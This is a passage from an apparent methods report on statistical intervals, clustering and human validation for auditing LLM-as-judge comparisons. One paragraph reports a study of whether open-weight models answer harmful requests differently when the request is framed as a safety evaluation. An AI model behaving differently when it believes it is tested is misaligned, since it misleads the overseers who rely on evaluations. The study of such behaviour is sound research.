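Anglin's samples with few texts per person are the most similar to the audit. Their design effect is about 1.2, close to the 1.3 for CBEA+LCV's share, while samples with 30 texts per person have a design effect of almost 4. The audit also has more clusters than any of Anglin's samples, and its main share is 50%, where intervals are most reliable. Bowyer and colleagues' clustered test differs from the audit because its settings imply twice the audit's correlation and many of its true accuracies are near 0 or 100%.

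Arawjo's paired comparisons have the same form as the audit's margin, since each item can favour one system, the other or neither. But the audit's selections split 90 to 55 between CBEA+LCV and raw prompt stuffing, which is far less lopsided than Arawjo's hardest cases. An approximate calculation from the audit's numbers gives coverage within about a percentage point of 95% for the intervals on CBEA+LCV's share and on the margin. A blanket rule against bootstrapping fewer than 100 items doesn't undermine these two intervals, though it is sensible for software that has to handle any data.

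### Rare outcomes

The interval for the tie share is less reliable. It runs from 0% to 3.9%, but the judges declared three ties, so the true share can't be zero. An audit with no ties would have produced an even worse interval, from 0% to 0%, because resampling can't produce an outcome that isn't in the data.

Suppose the true tie share were half the observed one, or one tie per 60 cases on average. About 22% of audits with 90 cases would then contain no ties, and their intervals would all miss the true value. Coverage could not exceed 78%, however many resamples the auditors drew.

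Bootstrap intervals also cover the true value too rarely when accuracy is near 100%. When Anglin simulated samples of ten independent texts with a true accuracy of 95%, the percentile bootstrap interval contained the true value only 38% of the time. About 60% of such samples contain no errors, so their intervals shrink to a single point at 100%. The BCa method had better coverage, but it was still too low with fewer than 75 texts.

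Rare outcomes cause a further problem if the auditor must fit a statistical model to every resample. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether models behave differently when a request is described as part of a safety evaluation. They collected 84 responses to each of 20 requests from two versions of the model OLMo-3, one before and one after it was trained to follow instructions. In one analysis, they examined whether this training changed the effect of the evaluation wording on harmful answers.

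Burnat and Davidson got p = 0.025 from a standard test with clustered errors. When they resampled the 20 requests 1,000 times, the model could not be fitted in 26 resamples, and the rest gave p = 0.18. They attribute the difference to a small fraction of resamples that contained almost no harmful answers, which made the standard errors unstable. The effect had the same direction in 99.5% of resamples, and they kept 0.025 as their main result.

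That choice is debatable, because a single request produced 29 of the trained version's 48 harmful answers. That request is missing from about 36% of resamples, so the bootstrap was bound to be unstable. The standard test depends on the same request and also uses a large-sample approximation, which is doubtful with 20 clusters. For refusals, which were much more common than harmful answers, the two methods nearly agreed, with p-values of 0.050 and 0.062.

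Winner shares don't require a fitted model, so Tang and colleagues' bootstrap can't fail in this way. It could if auditors modelled ties, or wins for the weakest system, separately for each type of case.

### Other intervals and when to use them

For a single share, the Wilson interval is a good replacement when the share is near 0 or 100%. With *n* independent selections, an observed share *p* and *z* = 1.96, it is

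[np + z²/2 ± z√(np(1 − p) + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

The formula moves the centre of the interval slightly towards 50%, as if the auditor had added about two selections for the system and two against it. The interval stays between 0 and 100% and doesn't shrink to a point when an outcome never occurs. The Agresti–Coull interval is a simpler version that adds exactly two of each and then uses the ordinary formula.

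With clustered data, *n* has to be the effective sample size, the number of selections divided by the design effect. Anglin recommends also multiplying this by (1.96/t)², where t is the critical value of a t interval for that number of clusters. For the validator-only system's share, 180 selections and a design effect of 1.55 give an effective size of 116, or 113 after Anglin's adjustment. The Wilson interval is then 11.8% to 25.9%, compared with the published 11.1% to 25.0%. In Anglin's samples of 20 people with about 30 texts each, the adjustment raised the Agresti–Coull interval's coverage from 93.0% to 94.7%.

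A pseudo-count bootstrap applies the same idea to resampling. The auditor adds one invented case, with one selection for the outcome and one against it, and then resamples as usual. This correction kept the coverage of Anglin's cluster bootstrap close to 95% with few texts per person. It's most useful for statistics that have no simple formula. Adding more invented data can reduce coverage. In Anglin's tests with independent texts, coverage fell to as little as 25% in some small samples when two invented successes and two failures were added.

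For the three ties, which probably came from three different cases, the methods give these intervals:

| Method | 95% interval for the tie share |
|---|---|
| Case-cluster bootstrap, as published | 0% to 3.9% |
| Pseudo-count cluster bootstrap | 0.5% to 4.4% |
| Wilson | 0.6% to 4.8% |
| Agresti–Coull | 0.4% to 5.1% |

A hierarchical bootstrap redraws the cases and then the selections within each case. Anglin found that it worked better than the cluster bootstrap with about 30 texts per person but was too cautious with about 3. It would be too cautious for this audit as well. The second draw would often pick the same judge twice, so a case in which only one of the two judges selected CBEA+LCV would often become unanimous. This would widen the interval for CBEA+LCV's share from plus or minus 8.3 points to about 9.4, even though both judges assessed every case.

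Bayesian hierarchical models are most useful when the data are sparse or have several levels, such as selections grouped by case and cases grouped by type. They can estimate a rate for each type using data from the other types as well. Bowyer and colleagues' clustered model handles only success or failure, so an audit with three systems and ties would need an extended version.

These models can also understate uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers. When the researchers averaged the results for each paper, the difference in factual correctness between the top-rated human reviewer and GPT-5.2 had a p-value of 0.046. A Bayesian model of the individual points in the reviews gave a value below 0.001, and the researchers attribute the smaller value to the model's greater statistical power. However, the model assumes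 that the gap between the two reviewers is the same for every paper, so it will understate the uncertainty if the gap varies.

Burnat and Davidson used the same software routine for refusals, and its interval was little more than half as wide as the one from clustered standard errors. They warn that the routine's approximation understates the chance of extreme values in small samples. An auditor who chooses a Bayesian model should therefore let the difference between systems vary by case, and check the interval's coverage on simulated data that don't follow the model exactly.

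Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, an adjusted version of the ordinary formula, for the difference between two systems on pass/fail items. It had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method for paired results. An auditor could use it for one judge's selections. With two judges, a t interval on the 90 case differences is simpler.

### Cases built from the same pattern

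All of these methods assume that the cases are independent, which is questionable here because Tang and colleagues wrote synthetic cases around each of several general patterns, drawn from failures they had seen in a deployed assistant. The benchmark's 360 cases fall into six groups of 60. Four groups cover the failures that CBEA+LCV was designed to prevent, such as treating a hint as a firm condition or recommending something when no option fits. Of the other two, one covers conditions with a hidden exception, and the other covers sound recommendations that the final wording might distort.

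Cases from one group may favour the same system. CBEA+LCV, for example, might win most cases in which no option fits and few of those that depend on wording. The published results don't break the selections down by group.

The paper calls the 90 audited cases "held-out", but doesn't say how the team chose them, how many came from each group, or whether they are among the 360. It's also unclear what they were held out from, because the team set the method's weights in advance and did not tune them on data. The team's review materials may show the group counts.

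Whether the groups should count as clusters depends on the claim, as with the subjects in MMLU-Pro. If the claim is only about these six patterns in the same proportions, the auditors can resample cases. They could also resample separately within each group, which would narrow the interval if the groups differ. The auditors should treat each group as a cluster if the claim is about other ways an assistant might fail.

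The table shows how much this affects the margin. Except for the published interval, the figures are approximate calculations that assume the team drew the 90 cases at random, with 15 from each group.

| What the margin should describe | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own 360 cases | 6.9 to 32.0 |
| An endless supply of cases made the same way | 5.0 to 33.9 (published) |
| Other failure patterns, if cases in a group are no more alike than any others | 0.5 to 38.4 |
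| Other failure patterns, with a correlation of 0.05 within groups | −5.3 to 44.2 |
| Requests from real users | can't be calculated from the audit |

The interval for the 360 cases is narrower because the audit would already cover a quarter of them. For other patterns, the interval is wide mainly because six groups provide little information about how much patterns differ. Even a within-group correlation of 0.01 would make this interval include zero. Bootstrapping the six groups would not solve this, because the percentile interval is about 30% too narrow with so few groups. CBEA+LCV's lead is therefore reasonably secure for cases like these, but the audit is not enough to show that it would hold for new kinds of failure.

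The margin for real users also depends on how often each type of case arises. Tang and colleagues describe the benchmark as "diagnostic, not distributional", meaning it tests chosen weaknesses without estimating their frequency. Suppose CBEA+LCV led by 60 points in cases where no option fits and by 11.3 points in all the others. With one-sixth of the cases in the first group, the overall margin would be the observed 19.4 points. If only 2% of real requests belonged to that group, the margin would be 12.3 points, even though performance on each type of case was unchanged.

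### How many cases would halve the interval

The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the margin's interval would take four times as many, or 360 cases and 720 selections. If the observed lead stayed at 19.4 points, the interval would run from about 12.2 to 26.7. The benchmark contains 360 cases, so the team could have reached this precision by auditing all of them.

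This calculation applies to new cases made in the same way. Extra cases from the same six groups help much less with a claim about other failure patterns. With a correlation of 0.05 within groups, going from 15 to 60 cases per group would narrow the interval by only 24%, and no number of extra cases per group could narrow it by more than about a third. Similarly, in Anglin's calculations for a fixed total of 400 texts and a correlation of 0.1, the interval widens from plus or minus 4.3 points with 10 texts per person to plus or minus 9.3 points with 50. A team able to write 360 cases would do better to write 15 for each of 24 patterns, which would at least halve the interval for other failure patterns.

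## What a second judge adds

Tang and colleagues' audit used two judges, DeepSeek and Qwen. The judges gave an output the same rubric score 81.7% of the time but named the same winner in only 60% of cases. Their agreement on winners is about 0.36 after correcting for chance with the pooled winner shares. Kappa instead uses each judge's own shares, which the team didn't publish. If those shares differ, kappa is a little above 0.36.

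A few score differences per case may explain why the judges agreed on 81.7% of scores but only 60% of winners. Each case has 18 rubric scores (three outputs on six dimensions), and the judges differed on about three of them. CBEA+LCV and raw prompt stuffing had similar average scores, so three differences can easily change the winner. Of the 296 differences in the audit, 183 were on evidence coverage and consequence continuity, where the judges matched about two-thirds of the time. They matched over 90% of the time on surface coherence, but the average score there was 1.83 out of 2, so two judges who placed their few low scores at random would still have matched at least 71% of the time.

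The widths of the published intervals allow a rough estimate of how the selections paired up.

| Outcome | Cases in which both judges chose it | Selections from the 36 cases with different verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| CBEA+LCV | about 29 | about 32 |
| Raw prompt stuffing | about 15 | about 25 |
| Validator-only | about 10 | about 12 |
| Tie | 0 | 3 |

CBEA+LCV leads raw prompt stuffing by 35 selections, and about 28 of those come from cases on which the judges agreed. This agreement supports CBEA+LCV if it occurs when one output is clearly more faithful, but the table would look the same if both judges favored outputs that ask a question. The 36 split cases are also ambiguous, because the outputs may have been about equally faithful or one judge may have misread the outputs. The auditors could check whether the rubric totals were closer in the split cases than in the agreed ones.

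### How agreement can mislead

Suppose two judges choose between two outputs, and each is right 80% of the time. The table compares judges whose errors are unrelated with judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.4.

| | Unrelated errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.0% | 70.4% |
| Both wrong | 4.0% | 10.4% |
| Judges disagree | 32.0% | 19.2% |
| Chance that a shared verdict is right | 94.1% | 87.1% |

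The second pair of judges agree more often, but the verdicts they agree on are less reliable. An auditor who sees only the verdicts can't tell whether a high agreement rate comes from accuracy or from mistakes both judges make.

Judges can share specific mistakes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges with small edits to a text, some of which changed its substance and others only its style. The judges scored 0.945 for ignoring changes of style but only 0.319 for responding to changes of substance. All seven were better at detecting that a claim had become broader than that it had become firmer. This weakness would matter in Tang and colleagues' audit, where two judges could agree because both missed prose that turns a hint into a commitment, one of the failures at issue.

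### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the extent to which judges make the same mistakes. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

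The number of effective votes is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The denominator is the design effect, with judges in place of selections. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges supplied 9 / 4.13, or 2.18, effective votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31), compared with 1.96 for five judges. Adding more similarly correlated judges could not raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

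All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, and 90.9% of those answers were correct. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed. The majority vote was correct on 72.0% of all pairs, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). In Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same error rates, the majority vote was correct about 94% of the time.

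Two other sets of sentences gave 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes, and on both the best judge beat the majority. Kohli also used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers and the correct choice is known. On this task, which is closer to a fidelity audit, the nine judges gave 1.99 effective votes. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the result on the original sentences. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

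The formula counts every cause of shared error, including items that are hard for everyone. In Kohli's comparison with people, difficulty explains only a small part of the overlap. Ten simulated human labels per pair, drawn independently from the hundred people's answers, supplied only 5.8 effective votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 from the items alone, against 0.39 for the models. A more serious doubt is that some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings, because 36 of the 51 pairs that all nine judges got wrong were in the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most.

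On average, two judges from Kohli's panel supplied 1.45 effective votes. The equivalent figure for Tang and colleagues' judges is unknown, because calculating it requires knowing which selections were wrong. The correlation of about 0.3 between their selections doesn't measure shared errors, since two perfect judges would have a correlation of 1 and make no errors.

### Larger and more varied panels

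Adding many more judges doesn't help much. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on similar language tasks and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes by a similar measure. They made small panels more diverse and more accurate by replacing one or two of the most accurate judges, which largely repeated each other's errors, with less accurate models that made different mistakes. However, they needed human labels to find these swaps.

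In *SynthAVE* (2026), an e-commerce study, 21 judge configurations supplied about 2.6 effective votes. The panel still outperformed every individual judge, so a panel can be useful even with few effective votes. Judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, which is a good reason to choose a second judge from another developer. In Kohli's panel, however, the difference was small (0.44 against 0.39), and the two judges with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers.

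*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether adding a judge from a second company makes a conclusion more reliable. Five judges compared 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which users had already voted. The votes showed a clear preference between two systems in 23 match-ups. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters in 22 of these and reached the same wrong conclusion in the other, so comparing the two judges did not reveal the error.

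GPT-6 Luna was much less reliable by this standard. It reached a statistically significant conclusion in 14 match-ups and agreed with the voters in seven of them. When Han and Kim kept only the conclusions that Haiku and Luna shared, seven of eight matched the voters, but the other 15 match-ups had no conclusion. A second judge can therefore filter out an unreliable judge's mistakes, but this leaves many match-ups undecided. An auditor who saw so many undecided match-ups would know that something was wrong, but not which judge to distrust.

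### Keeping weak judges and calibrating them

Li (2026) argues in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* for keeping weak judges. With two possible verdicts, a judge that is wrong 70% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, provided the auditor knows this and reverses its verdicts. Li used half of each of four benchmarks with known answers to estimate the judges' reliability and calibrate their combined verdict, so that a stated 80% probability is right about 80% of the time. On the other half, the full panel gave better probabilities than the three or five most accurate judges on all four benchmarks. Without calibration, selecting the most accurate judges worked better. On JudgeBench, the best three were right 80.3% of the time, against 73.9% for all 38.

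This is compatible with Kohli's results. Even if a further verdict mostly repeats the others, it can't make an ideally calibrated probability worse, but it may improve it very little. Kohli tried weighting the judges by their accuracy, along with other established ways of combining votes. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and independent judges.

Li's experiments are also weaker evidence than they appear. On JudgeBench, calibrating a single combined score raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 99.9%. Rescaling a score adds no information about individual pairs, so such a large jump probably means that the correct answer was coded the same way in nearly every pair. The calibrator could then succeed by always predicting that code. The theoretical argument for keeping weak judges doesn't depend on these results.

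Calibration also needs correct labels from the same kind of cases. Li's preferred method needed about 30 labels, and labels from easy pairs carried over only partly to hard ones. For Tang and colleagues' audit, people would have to choose the most faithful output in a varied sample of the 90 cases. The audit has no such labels, so its judges cannot be calibrated.

Even without labels, an auditor can estimate which judges best distinguish between systems. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bradley–Terry model by giving each judge its own sensitivity to differences in quality. In the paper's simulations, the ordinary model, which assumes that all judges are equally sensitive, produced 95% intervals that missed the true values more often as the number of comparisons grew, because the extra data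 narrowed the intervals around a biased estimate. The new model kept coverage close to 95%, but it measures each judge's sensitivity against the ranking it infers from all the judges, so if most of them share a bias, it will count that bias as quality.

### Preference for a model family

A second judge can also bring a bias toward particular systems. It may favour its own answers (self-preference) or those of other models from its family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested for this family bias with four families of open-weight models. A judge from each family compared answers from all four families to 194 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders and never assessing its own output.

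As in the clinical study of self-preference, the simplest measure, which compares a judge's support for its own model's answers with its support for the others, mixes bias with quality. It gave a bias of 16 percentage points for the Qwen judge and almost none for the Yi judge, but the panel as a whole rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges' support for the same answers. Support in the table is the share of comparisons won, with a tie or a reversed verdict counting as half.

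| Answers from | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.) Every family's judge favoured its own family, and Yi's bias was as large as Qwen's. A Qwen judge might still be better than the others at recognising the strengths of Qwen answers. To check this, Awuni and colleagues added the human verdict to their analysis of 248 comparisons on which two human annotators agreed. The family preference did not shrink. Familiarity may explain part of the preference, because judges found text from their own family more predictable, and adjusting for this reduced the statistical effect by 61%.

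These are older models, and they changed their verdict in 55% of pairs when the order was reversed, so the exact sizes may not apply to current judges. Han and Kim found a less regular pattern in newer models. Three of the five judges they tested favoured systems from the judge's own company, Haiku did the opposite, and Luna favoured Anthropic's systems over those of its maker, OpenAI.

Judges' preference for their own model family matters little in Tang and colleagues' audit, because its three systems apparently shared one model. If systems use different models, the choice of judges can decide the result. When one judge in Awuni and colleagues' panel came from the same model family as one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel.

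### Why the interval covers cases and not judges

Tang and colleagues keep the same two judges in every resample, which statisticians call treating the judges as fixed, so their interval for the margin covers new cases but not other models, model versions or prompts. Kohli states the same limit for the interval around 2.18 effective votes, which covers new items only for "these specific judges".

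Treating the judges as fixed is appropriate if the claim is about what DeepSeek and Qwen select. A claim about model judges in general has to allow for other judges, which can differ a great deal. Han and Kim ranked nine systems with each judge and compared the 36 pairwise orderings with those from the human votes. Two judges each got only two orderings wrong, while Luna got 15 wrong, so Luna disagreed with each of those two judges on at least 13 orderings.

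Resampling the judges along with the cases does not solve the problem when there are only two judges. Suppose DeepSeek's selections alone gave CBEA+LCV a margin of 24.4 points and Qwen's gave 14.4, which would average to the published 19.4. (The real figures for each judge are unpublished.) Drawing two judges with replacement gives DeepSeek twice in a quarter of resamples, Qwen twice in another quarter, and one of each in the rest. Leaving aside variation between cases, the margin can only be 14.4, 19.4 or 24.4, so the percentile interval runs from 14.4 to 24.4 and cannot reflect the possibility that another judge would prefer raw prompt stuffing.

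If the two judges were random draws from all possible judges, they would fall on opposite sides of the median judge only half the time, so this "95%" interval would contain the median judge's margin about 50% of the time. A t interval accounts for having only two observations, but it multiplies the standard error of 5 points by 12.7 and runs from −44 to 83 points. The data can't narrow it, because a single difference between two judges is very little evidence of how much judges differ in general.

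### What auditors can do instead

The easiest improvement is to publish the results for each judge. Tang and colleagues report that both judges favoured CBEA+LCV, but not by how much. With 90 cases, the interval would be roughly plus or minus 18 points for each judge's margin and about plus or minus 22 points for the difference between the two margins. Similar results from both judges would therefore be weak evidence that they behave alike, and a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance.

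Using more than two judges, from different families, would help more. If five judges' margins varied as much as those of the two in the invented example, the t interval for variation between judges would be about plus or minus 9 points instead of 64. The interval would still be only a guide, since auditors don't pick judges at random and developers train their models on much of the same text.

With three or more judges, the auditor can also recompute the margin leaving out each judge in turn. If the lead disappears without one judge, the conclusion depends on that judge. Awuni and colleagues found that removing the Qwen judge cut the average family preference from 6.7 points to 3.7, while removing any other judge raised it to between 7.1 and 9.1. Kohli had human labels to check against, and found that removing any one of six judges made the majority vote more accurate, by about a point at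 most. Leaving judges out can't expose an error that all of them make, such as rewarding a clarifying question whose answer is already in the user's file.

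## How judges compare with people

To find mistakes that all the model judges share, an auditor has to ask people to judge the same outputs. Without these human verdicts, we don't know how often careful readers would have picked the same winners as Tang and colleagues' two judges.

### A blind validation, step by step

For an audit like theirs, a sound human validation would take six steps.

1. Draw a random sample of the items that the judge assessed. With only 90 cases, the auditor can use them all.
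2. Give each rater the judge's packet, with the same outputs, reference, question and permitted verdicts, including a tie.
3. Hide the systems' names and the judge's verdicts, and shuffle the outputs separately for each rater.
4. Have at least three people assess every item, and record their verdicts before they discuss anything.
5. Measure how often the people agree with each other, and use that as the yardstick for the judge's agreement with them.
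6. Count which system gained from each disagreement between the judge and the people.

A hand-picked sample tends to contain clear cases, on which almost any judge agrees with people. Giving the raters and the judge the same packet makes their disagreements easier to interpret. If the raters saw a user's whole profile and the judge saw only the reference, the judge may have read the outputs correctly but lacked a fact that the raters had. An auditor who suspects that the reference leaves out something important can give the profile to a second group of raters. Any difference between the two groups then reflects the reference, because the judge is in neither group.

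A common comparison makes a judge look too good relative to people by setting the judge's agreement with a majority vote against the agreement between two people. Suppose three people and a judge each pick the better of two outputs 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Two of the people will agree with each other 68% of the time, but the judge will agree with the majority of the three 74% of the time, because a majority makes fewer mistakes than one person. The judge then looks better than a person even though it is equally accurate. A fair comparison sets the agreement between the judge and each person against the agreement between pairs of people, or measures both the judge and one person against the remaining people.

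### Asking people to check the judge's reasoning

Some teams use a quicker method, in which people see the judge's verdict and explanation and say whether they agree. *RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark for anomaly detection, chose this method because blind scoring might tire the raters, and a sample small enough to avoid this might be too small to be useful. Five experts saw the correct answer, the model's answer, and GPT-5's score and explanation for 370 questions. They agreed with the judge 93.8% of the time.

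This method checks whether a verdict is defensible, which is a weaker test than whether people would have reached it themselves. When two outputs are about equally good, a rater can honestly accept either verdict. A fluent explanation also gives the rater a reason to see the outputs as the judge did.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Better with Experience*, used both methods to check one judge, GPT-4.1. Their system, EvoNote, writes Community Notes, the short corrections that appear under misleading posts on X. GPT-4.1 compared EvoNote's notes on health posts with notes written by people, judging how understandable, meaningful, usable and trustworthy each one was.

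In the first check, three people read 100 randomly chosen comparisons along with GPT-4.1's decisions and reasons. The majority accepted GPT-4.1's judgment as accurate in 98 of them. The second check used a separate random sample of 100 comparisons. Three people saw the two notes in random order, labelled only "Note 1" and "Note 2", and chose the better one without knowing what GPT-4.1 had decided. The majority choice matched GPT-4.1's in 91 comparisons.

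Chance could explain part of the seven-point gap, since each sample had only 100 comparisons. The blind figure is still more reliable, because it compares the judge with choices people made on their own. The blind check also recorded which note people preferred, so it can show the direction of the judge's errors.

### Errors that run one way

| | Judge preferred EvoNote | Judge preferred the human-written note |
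|---|---|---|
| People preferred EvoNote | 86 | 9 |
| People preferred the human-written note | 0 | 5 |

The judge, GPT-4.1, preferred EvoNote in 86 of the 100 comparisons, and people preferred it in 95. In all nine disagreements, people preferred EvoNote and the judge did not. If each disagreement had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all nine going the same way would be 1 in 256. The judge understated EvoNote's lead, which supports Fu and colleagues' conclusion that it showed no bias in favour of their system.

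GPT-4.1 agreed with people 91% of the time, but always choosing EvoNote, without reading the notes, would have given 95% agreement. Corrected for chance, GPT-4.1's agreement has a kappa of 0.49. People agreed with it every time it chose EvoNote, but in only 5 of the 14 cases where it preferred the human-written note.

One-sided errors did not change the winner here because EvoNote was so far ahead, but they can in a closer contest. In Tang and colleagues' audit, CBEA+LCV received 90 of the 180 selections and raw prompt stuffing received 55. If people had given 18 of those 90 to raw prompt stuffing and agreed with the judges on the rest, raw prompt stuffing would have won by 73 to 72, even with the judges and people agreeing on 90% of selections.

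A judge can have high chance-corrected agreement with people and still overestimate how often a behaviour occurs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a model grader that flags responses that agree inappropriately with the user. Three people labelled 299 responses without seeing the grader's labels. The grader flagged all 131 responses that the majority had marked as inappropriate agreement, and its kappa with the majority was 0.84. That kappa implies about 24 false alarms, so the grader would put the rate of inappropriate agreement at 52%, compared with 44% from the majority labels.

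In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge's most common error was to accept something that people rejected. The paper calls leniency the preferable kind of error for a benchmark that ranks models, but leniency is harmless only if every model benefits about equally. A system that often writes plausible but incomplete answers would gain more from a lenient judge than one that usually gets full marks.

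An auditor should therefore publish the whole table of human and model verdicts, which is also the starting point for correcting the winner shares statistically.

### How closely judges match people

Judges' agreement with people varies widely by task. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) used judges to decide whether a model had helped with or refused a request for research misconduct. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used them to check proposed scientific laws against a list of constraints and a hidden equation, and to detect formulas that models had memorised. In *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), the judge sorted replies to people who wanted to get around an unjust rule. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge decided whether a response violated a particular rule.

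| Source | Sample | Judge's kappa with people | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattison and colleagues, type of reply | 200 replies, 2 people | 0.89 and 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Meguimtsop and colleagues | 1,000 responses, 3 people | 0.86 and 0.87 (two judges) | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Huang and colleagues | 135 items per judge, 5 experts | 0.77 to 0.84 (three tasks) | range includes the judge's value on each task |
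| *EUDAIMONIA* | 90 responses, 6 people | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *BLUEX v2* | 200 marking decisions, 2 people | 0.64 and 0.69 | 0.82 |

Huang and colleagues compared each judge with the majority of five experts but calculated the range of human agreement from pairs of experts. This difference slightly favours the judge. Meguimtsop and colleagues also compared the judges with each person separately and got kappas from 0.80 to 0.92, so their result doesn't depend on using a consensus.

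Agreement tends to be lower when judges choose the better of two answers. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports that a judge of caregiver agents matched the majority of three people on 81.3% of 400 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.64. Agreement can be lower still on open-ended chat. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compared six models with experts on 120 pairs of conversations from MT-Bench. The best model, GPT-4o, matched the experts' majority verdict 68% of the time, while pairs of experts matched each other 66% of the time. A model newer than GPT-4o can't match people much more consistently if the people themselves disagree on a third of the pairs.

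Ties probably explain part of that disagreement. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, their average kappa was 0.68. An auditor can therefore report agreement separately for items on which both the judge and the people picked a winner. Otherwise, a judge that rarely calls ties may look worse at telling good outputs from bad than it is.

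### What separates good agreement from poor

The rows in the table differ in their judges, raters and proportions of easy items, so comparing them reveals little about why agreement varies. Pattison and colleagues' study is more informative because the same judge answered several questions about the same replies. The judge agreed almost perfectly with both reviewers on whether a reply helped, refused outright or deflected the request. Agreement was much lower on whether the reply engaged with the reasons against the rule (kappas of 0.59 and 0.51) and whether a refusal cited some independent harm (0.56 and 0.50).

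The type of reply is usually clear from the text, but the other two questions require deciding how much discussion counts. The judge gave too many yes verdicts on both. When it gave a no verdict, the reviewers' consensus matched it 96% of the time on engagement and 100% on harm. One of the paper's main findings is that models engaged with the case against the rule in 57.5% of replies. That figure counts the judge's yes verdicts, so it is probably too high.

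Judges may also agree more closely with experts when they can test a claim instead of relying on an impression. Huang and colleagues' judge could run code to test whether a proposed law met each constraint, and its agreement with experts on scientific validity was 0.82. The study didn't compare it with a judge that couldn't run code, so the ability to run code is only a plausible explanation for that agreement.

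A fidelity audit includes both kinds of question. A judge can easily see whether a recommended flat costs more than £1,200 a month. Deciding whether a sentence turns the user's passing remark into a firm commitment is more like the questions that Pattison and colleagues' judge did poorly on. Choosing the most faithful of three outputs combines many such decisions, so an auditor should measure how well the judge and people agree on the winners rather than infer it from their agreement on rubric scores.

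### Rare mistakes

Overall agreement with people can be very high even if a judge misses most of the cases that matter. The clearest example comes from benchmarks of minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, with a label that says which one is acceptable. Native speakers normally check these labels. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) tested whether Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna could replace them.

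Tang and Qu had the individual choices of about 20 people per pair for 348 pairs of English sentences. In 19 pairs, no more than half of the people chose the sentence labelled acceptable. Tang and Qu compared the models with panels of one, three and five people, using the remaining people's choices as the standard.

When the models chose between the two sentences, they agreed with the majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, compared with 93.4% for a panel of five people. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs with a rejected label, while one person caught 47%. About 95% of the labels were sound, so a validator that approved every pair would have agreed with the majority about as often as the models did.

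Asking the models to rate each sentence separately caught 38% to 52% of the bad labels but raised many more false alarms. Tang and Qu combined the two types of error in an F1 score, which is high only if a validator finds most of the bad labels and most of its alarms are correct. In English, the best model scored 0.254, compared with 0.239 for one person and 0.331 for three. On 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, the majority vote of the three models did best, scoring 0.366 against 0.304 for one person and 0.409 for three. By these estimates, no validator matched three people. The English comparison is imprecise because it depends on 19 pairs, and its interval doesn't rule out that the best model matches three people.

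The validators also tended to raise false alarms on sentences that the models the benchmark was meant to test got wrong. Tang and Qu tested ten smaller language models on the same pairs. Among the pairs that people considered sound, the ten models scored 18.9 points lower on those flagged by the main validator, Gemini with separate ratings, than on those it accepted. Removing every flagged pair raised the ten models' scores by 5.6 points more than removing the same number at random. A repeat in Dutch, with the method fixed in advance, found a gap of 13.4 points.

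The same thing could happen in a fidelity audit, because a judge may overlook a subtle breach for the same reason that the system committed it. If breaches are rare, missing them will barely lower overall agreement. The auditor can add a second sample of outputs known to break a condition and report how many the judge catches. Tang and colleagues' automatic checks could supply some of these outputs, but human readers would have to find the breaches that appear only in the prose.

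### The alternative annotator test

Agreement figures don't show how much agreement is enough. Calderon and colleagues propose the alternative annotator test for deciding when a judge can replace a human rater. It works on items that at least three people have rated.

1. Set one person aside. On each item, calculate what share of the remaining people gave the same verdict as the judge, and what share gave the same verdict as the person set aside.
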